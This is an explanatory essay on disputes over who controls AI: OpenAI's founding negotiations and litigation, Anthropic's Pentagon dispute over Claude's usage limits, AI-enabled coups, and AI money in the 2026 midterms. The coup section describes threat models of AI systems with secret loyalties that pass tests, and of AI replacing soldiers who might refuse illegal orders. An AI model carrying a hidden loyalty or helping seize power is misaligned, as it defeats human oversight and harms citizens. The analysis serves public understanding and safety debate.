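On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

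A month later he proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Although this first plan was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few, the five of them would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that was not obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all".

OpenAI launched that December. Musk's draft of the announcement promised to spread AI widely, so that its power "evolves toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". This resembles Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but the draft gave no method for finding out what humanity wants. Altman's version dropped the phrase and kept the warning against concentrated power. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, came closer to describing a mechanism in answers he drafted for *Wired* in 2016. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they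 could keep any one bad actor in check. Madison had hoped that the many factions in a republic would check one another in a similar way.

The founders' main fear was DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He may also have disagreed with Google's co-founder Larry Page about what future would be good. The physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017) how Page, at a party, defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. This resembles the quarrel de Garis predicted between Cosmists and Terrans. But Page had no part in OpenAI, and the founders who later fought one another were all on the same side against Google.

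### The 2017 negotiation

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, thought building it might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI probably needed a company that could take investors' money, and the founders spent about six weeks negotiating its terms.

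Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), which published its own selection of the emails. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI adds that on one call he said he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

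On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a list of seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to settle. They would accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread out after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

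Musk made a more detailed offer on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every new member, preserving his majority for as long as he liked. These voting rules created a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, because Musk's control would shrink only if he continued to want it to.

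Brockman and Sutskever raised much the same worry in a 20 September email to Musk and Altman, telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it as AGI came closer. Musk had also argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

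They had doubts about Altman too, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out. They could not see why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. (Brockman has since become a large political donor himself.)

Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to decide how much he could work with them.

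### Two departures

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He came to think that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the only realistic way to pay for the research. They refused, and he left the board in February, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company after all, with Altman as chief executive. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its directors could own a stake. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement in advance, and says his only feedback was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

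Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to take some people you trust and pursue your own. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said that a company's leaders must be trustworthy, and that working for someone whose motives are insincere just contributes to something bad. Anthropic tried to solve OpenAI's problem of control by creating a trust whose members own no shares but can appoint a majority of the board.

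### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, as did Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, three directors from outside the company. Brockman, who had shared Sutskever's doubts about Altman when they wrote the 2017 email together, resigned in protest.

Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever confirmed under oath in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development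 or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published this summary as it returned Altman to the board, so it is not neutral, but Toner's account also centres on Altman's honesty.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

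The founders had wanted a body that could restrain whoever ran the company, and the board had full legal authority to do so. But a board can't run an AI laboratory without researchers. Musk argued in 2017 that the co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. This turned out to be true of the staff as a whole, although they used that power to restore a chief executive. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so their threat to leave is weak evidence of what they thought about Altman's honesty. If AI systems eventually do most of the research, employees will lose this power.

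### Musk v. Altman

In March 2023 Musk started his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, but the board refused.

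His suit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. He mainly claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion in "ill-gotten gains", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

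OpenAI answered that it had never made a binding promise to remain only a nonprofit, and that it needed commercial investment because advanced AI is expensive to develop, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports. It also pointed out that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

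Some of the best evidence for Musk came from Brockman's private journal. In late 2017, while considering whether to say that he and the others were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the line while covering the ruling that sent the case to trial. OpenAI replied that Musk had cherry-picked the journal, and that the 2017 talks had ended because the others refused to give him full control.

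The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 with jury selection, and opening statements followed the next day. All parties had agreed that the jury would only advise Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

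Neither the jury nor the judge decided whose account of OpenAI's mission was right. The jurors decided only that any harm to Musk had occurred before the legal cut-off dates, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for the three claims. Because the verdict form required them to stop at that finding, they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

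Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He ordinarily can't do so while other parts of the suit are pending, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. She had not ruled, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, as of Mondaq's review of the case some time after 10 August (*AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026). xAI gave notice of appeal in July, but in its separate suit over trade secrets (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

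Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. In June the judge doubted whether the antitrust claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If the two sides settle, a court may never rule on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

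### Ends, money or distrust

The emails give little sign that the founders fought over what AGI should be for or what sort of world it should help to create. All seven questions in Zilis's list were about control, working time, shares and fundraising. In 2018, after Musk had left the board, Altman sent him a draft charter that promised to use AGI for everyone's benefit and not to "unduly concentrate power", and Musk replied "Sounds fine".

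This evidence has an obvious weakness, because a Cosmist and a Terran could both sign a promise to benefit all of humanity. The founders might have found deep differences if they had had to choose what to do with AGI. But they fell out long before they faced that choice, so any difference they had about ends did not start the fight.

The record better supports money as the motive. Musk wanted most of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and Brockman asked in his journal what would get him to a billion dollars. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so everyone involved had a strong motive to fight over it.

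But shares are easy to divide, and in 2017 the founders had nearly agreed how to divide them. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had kept quiet about control because they thought their equity was good enough. When they spoke up, they offered to give up the equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would let them work with Musk, though they may have known he would refuse. According to OpenAI, Musk turned down shares in the company several times after he left. People who cared only about money would probably have taken one of these deals.

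Status is harder to rule out as a motive, since a company has only one chief executive. Musk told the others that he hated being one but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Altman also wanted the title and got it. Wounded pride would also explain why Musk ended the talks in nine minutes. But it does not explain why Brockman and Sutskever, who were not asking to be chief executive, would risk losing both Musk and Altman over a clause about control.

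Distrust explains that risk best. They objected to what Musk might do later, whatever he intended at the time, and the board resisted Altman in 2023 because it no longer believed what he told it. Someone can always use distrust as a cover for ambition, and several of the people who warned against concentrated power went on to run AI companies of their own. The two motives can also work together, because an ambitious person easily believes that his rivals can't be trusted.

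### From distrust to another competitor

Distrust can produce a contest for control even between people who want exactly the same future. Suppose that two founders, A and B, care only about whether whoever controls AGI uses it well. Each thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that he would use it well and an 80 per cent chance that the other would. If A stays in a company that B controls, he sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. If he founds a rival with an even chance of reaching AGI first, he sees an 87.5 per cent chance (½ × 95 + ½ × 80). So he leaves, unless he thinks that racing would reduce the chance of a good outcome by more than 7.5 percentage points. B would do the same if A were in charge.

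Both men should prefer to share control if neither expects the other to push him out. Suppose that AGI could be misused only if both agreed to it, and that their chances of going wrong were independent. The chance of misuse would then be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so each would expect 0.99, more than he expects from controlling AGI alone. But if there is a chance *s* that B will push A out when AGI is near, sharing is worth only 0.99 − 0.19*s* to A. He does better to found a rival if *s* is above about 61 per cent, or above about 87 per cent if racing lowers the expected value of founding a rival by 0.05.

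The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether a promise to share power will be kept. A and B also disagree about which of them is more trustworthy, a factual question on which they can't both be right. Unfortunately, the most direct way to test this is to give one of them control of AGI.

The real founders repeatedly chose to start a new laboratory. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google, and Amodei started Anthropic because he wanted to work with people he trusted. Musk set up xAI after losing faith in OpenAI. Sutskever, who had tried at different times to restrain both Musk and Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Each could say that he was serving OpenAI's original aim, since Brockman had argued in 2016 that many agents of similar strength would keep one another in check. But each new laboratory also gave the others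 a reason to hurry.

OpenAI's founders saw this danger early. In their 2018 charter, they promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger, under the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Doing so would mean trusting a rival with AGI, and the founders had been unable to trust even one another with it.

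## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to work with people they trusted, and five years later they had to decide how far to trust a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of its Claude models, but the Department insisted that the government should decide. In February 2026 the government banned the company's products. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of the ban and reached opposite results.

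### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest public history of the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some activities that it forbade commercial customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

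In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Department's own AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft terms for three months. Amodei wanted to keep Claude from directing weapons by itself because he thought it was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He wanted a limit on surveillance because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. US agencies have bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine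 millions of these records into a file on every citizen. Amodei also offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting in a court declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience"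 agree.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Department six months to phase it out, and wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally determined, under two statutes, that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

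By then the armed forces relied on Claude in real operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used it in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that they also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described how the Department was hurrying to replace Anthropic's models.

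### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* explains that Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The rest of the case went to Lin in San Francisco.

The two statutes define supply chain risk in slightly different words. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The definition in 41 U.S.C. § 4713 has "any person" in place of "an adversary", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate".

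| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to object afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

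Lin held that Congress wrote § 3252 to stop covert sabotage, which does not include a company openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had written that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Department has installed it or see what users ask it. The government's lawyers dropped Michael's claim and relied instead on a loss of trust. But Michael's memo had partly blamed that loss of trust on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors but, as MeriTalk notes, left the Department free to choose another AI supplier.

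In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. His central argument, according to the National Law Review, was that Anthropic "manipulates" how Claude works when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that such refusals had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

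Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list about sabotage and malice, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, the government could call any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith. This is a serious problem for the majority, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The Secretary must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. But the majority let him exclude Anthropic entirely without checking each system for problems caused by Claude's limits.

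The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, and held that § 4713 does not require one. The rulings conflict over why the Department acted. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, so its refusal of the contract term must have been the cause. Lin reasoned that the two limits had stood for about two years without complaint, so the publicity must have been the cause. The refusal and the publicity culminated in the same week, so timing is weak evidence for either explanation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas because it demanded a change in the contract rather than silence. The government's filings in San Francisco support Lin because its lawyers said that the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

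On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, saying that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision, and Anthropic would normally wait for one before going to the Supreme Court. A settlement did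 not look close either, as Michael said on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

### Who should decide what Claude refuses

The government has a good argument even if Anthropic is not hostile. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected Amodei. If every maker of engines, radios and software could add its own rules to the law, commanders would have to remember during a battle which restrictions applied to which tool. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Department. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief on the government's side in Washington, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a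 risk even if it never intends sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

Amodei agreed that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic claims more narrowly that a developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, and may decline to sell it for a purpose the developer thinks unsafe or wrong, even a legal one, since the customer can then buy elsewhere. This view drew support from people who are not usual allies. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, former heads of the armed services, and Catholic theologians.

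Anthropic's argument weakens as the number of capable suppliers falls, because a refusal by the only capable supplier is close to a veto. But in February, Hegseth said he had many others to choose from. If so, Anthropic could refuse to take part in some military operations but could not prevent them.

Part of the dispute was about reliability, which tests could in principle settle. Anthropic thought Claude might kill the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared it might refuse at a critical moment. But a more capable Claude would strengthen Anthropic's objection to surveillance. Reuters reports that the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, a position no test could refute.

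There is less evidence that the two sides wanted different futures. Both wanted the United States to use AI to defend itself, and they had worked together for two years with the limits in place. That changed when the Department decided that suppliers should set no limits beyond the law. Hegseth found Anthropic's concerns understandable but still rejected the limits, which would make sense if he cared mainly about who decides. A view about who should decide is part of a vision of the good future, so in that limited sense this was a conflict of visions. Party politics may have added to the conflict. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and Anthropic had begun to fund election campaigning for AI regulation.

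OpenAI says its contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the Department can accept such limits, and it objected to Anthropic rather than to the limits. But their firmness depends on their wording, because a ban on what the law already forbids lets the government decide what the law means. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

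The two sides also had a commitment problem, made worse because neither could check whether the other kept its word. The Department told Lin's court that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" alter a future model to fit its own moral judgments, whatever the contract said. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, so it might never learn of a breach. Anthropic's attempt to be flexible made things worse. Michael said its leaders had offered at a December meeting to make exceptions to the limits if the Department phoned for permission at the time, and he later cited this as a demand for a role in approving operations. According to Freedom Bunker, he was still complaining in November that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider list than the two limits in the court record.

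### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a reason to worry about both sides' positions in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power illegally has so far needed many people's help, including soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would no longer need their consent.

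Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass every test but have a secret loyalty they later act on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack until nobody could resist.

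An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who sets a model's refusals. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders to obey, and each decides independently, with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, and there is an 80 per cent chance that its training lets it obey, the plot has an 80 per cent chance of success, because the copies all behave alike. Whoever trains that model makes all ten decisions at once. If models from three independent developers share the ten posts, the chance falls to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent.

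This is a reason to worry about unrestricted government use. Coups are illegal, but limiting a model to "all lawful uses" would not stop it from assisting one if it accepted the word of the president's own lawyers, who would say what was lawful during a crisis. Mass surveillance would help a president find his opponents, and autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers who might refuse to move against them. Anthropic's limits on these two uses therefore cover much of what a plotter would need.

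Contract terms, however, would hardly stop a president who was ready to break the constitution, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Department's systems. A refusal trained into the model might stop him, but the majority in Washington held that such a refusal can count as manipulation and so be grounds for excluding the company that built it.

Private control of those refusals raises the same concern, because a company that alone decides what military AI will refuse could also secretly decide whom it will obey. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to. She also relied on the Department's testing of each model before use, but testing is less reassuring if someone has designed a hidden loyalty to pass it.

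Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against such misuse, with audits for secret loyalties and several independent suppliers for critical systems. Congress could also write limits on military AI into law, which would address the government's complaint that nobody elected Amodei. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on reasoning from past coups. In those, the need for human cooperation has been a weaker check than the example suggests, because commanders do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so a small group that looks likely to win can win over an army. If so, AI would remove less protection than Davidson and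 his co-authors suppose, at least in countries where coups are already common. Established democracies have more protection to lose, because few officers there expect a coup to succeed.

Another objection is that AI is far from replacing an army. The US armed forces still depend on more than a million people, and a plotter's opponents would have AI systems too, which are good reasons to doubt that the danger is immediate. But if a government waited to set safeguards until machines had replaced most of its soldiers, it would have to negotiate them with whoever already commanded the machines.

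AI could even strengthen the check. A model that reliably refused unconstitutional orders might be harder to win over than a colonel, because a plotter cannot bribe it or threaten its family, though he could still try to trick or retrain it. The hardest case would be a disputed election in which two people each claimed to be president and each had a supporting court ruling. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would have to obey one of them or neither, and its developer would have determined which in advance, perhaps without knowing it.

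## The 2026 American elections and the dispute over the pace of AI

Congress could settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon by law. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, two networks of AI investors and executives spent heavily to influence who would win seats in Congress. They used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

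### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The network wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its backers argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

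Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run Public First. They want AI companies to be more open about their systems and governments to monitor the risks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Such a condition restricts less than it seems to, because a gift for policy work can free other donations for campaigning.

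Each network had one arm for each party, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". They disagreed more about what developers should be required to do, and whether states could impose those requirements, than about whether anyone should build advanced AI.

### Spending and results

Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. But White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found only $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs, across 68 seats in Congress. The counts probably differ because White used federal records of spending for or against particular candidates. These records leave out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

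Transfers between committees can also inflate a total if the same money is counted again when the receiving committee spends it on advertisements. By 14 October Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, but Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) points out that $47 million of it went to other committees. The Israeli news site Ynet gives lower figures, of $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. On either count, the groups that favour regulation spent more.

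The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's aims. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

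The attacks may have helped Bores for a time. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) noted in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support since they began. The attacks also led OpenAI's employees to object so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Employees had used their influence before, in 2023, when they restored a chief executive by threatening to leave.

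Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts their spending at nearly $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts it at $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

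NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress had won, with two races still uncalled, compared with ten of Public First's 17. The comparison is weak evidence of how much either network's money affected the results, because Leading the Future had put most of its general-election spending into safe seats. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance. It should expect about 41 wins even if its money has no effect.

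White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and thinks it is meant to buy or reward loyalty as well as raise the win rate. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent in 171 contests, and she counts 105 of them as safe. Public First helped Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, unseat a Republican congressman, but it had losses too. It spent $960,000 to help a Republican in Alabama win his primary, and he lost in November.

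Leading the Future supported some politicians who did not share its views. Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulation that its donors opposed. It also supported Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, with $200,000. The money may still buy access, which is most useful to a group that wants to stop a law. A bill must pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking one is easier than passing it.

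### What voters wanted

Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But 74 per cent said the same about the war in Iran, according to an analysis quoted in Kelley's *Weekly Grounding #163*, so people evidently named several factors. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reports that most voters put the economy first, followed by the state of democracy.

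The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this doesn't show how voters judged AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that voters were angry about the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI played some part but decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, which seems about right.

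Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports, however, that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. A person can vote against a noisy building that uses a lot of electricity without having any view about superintelligence. Many of these votes were therefore probably about resources, and cheaper power or a different site might have changed them.

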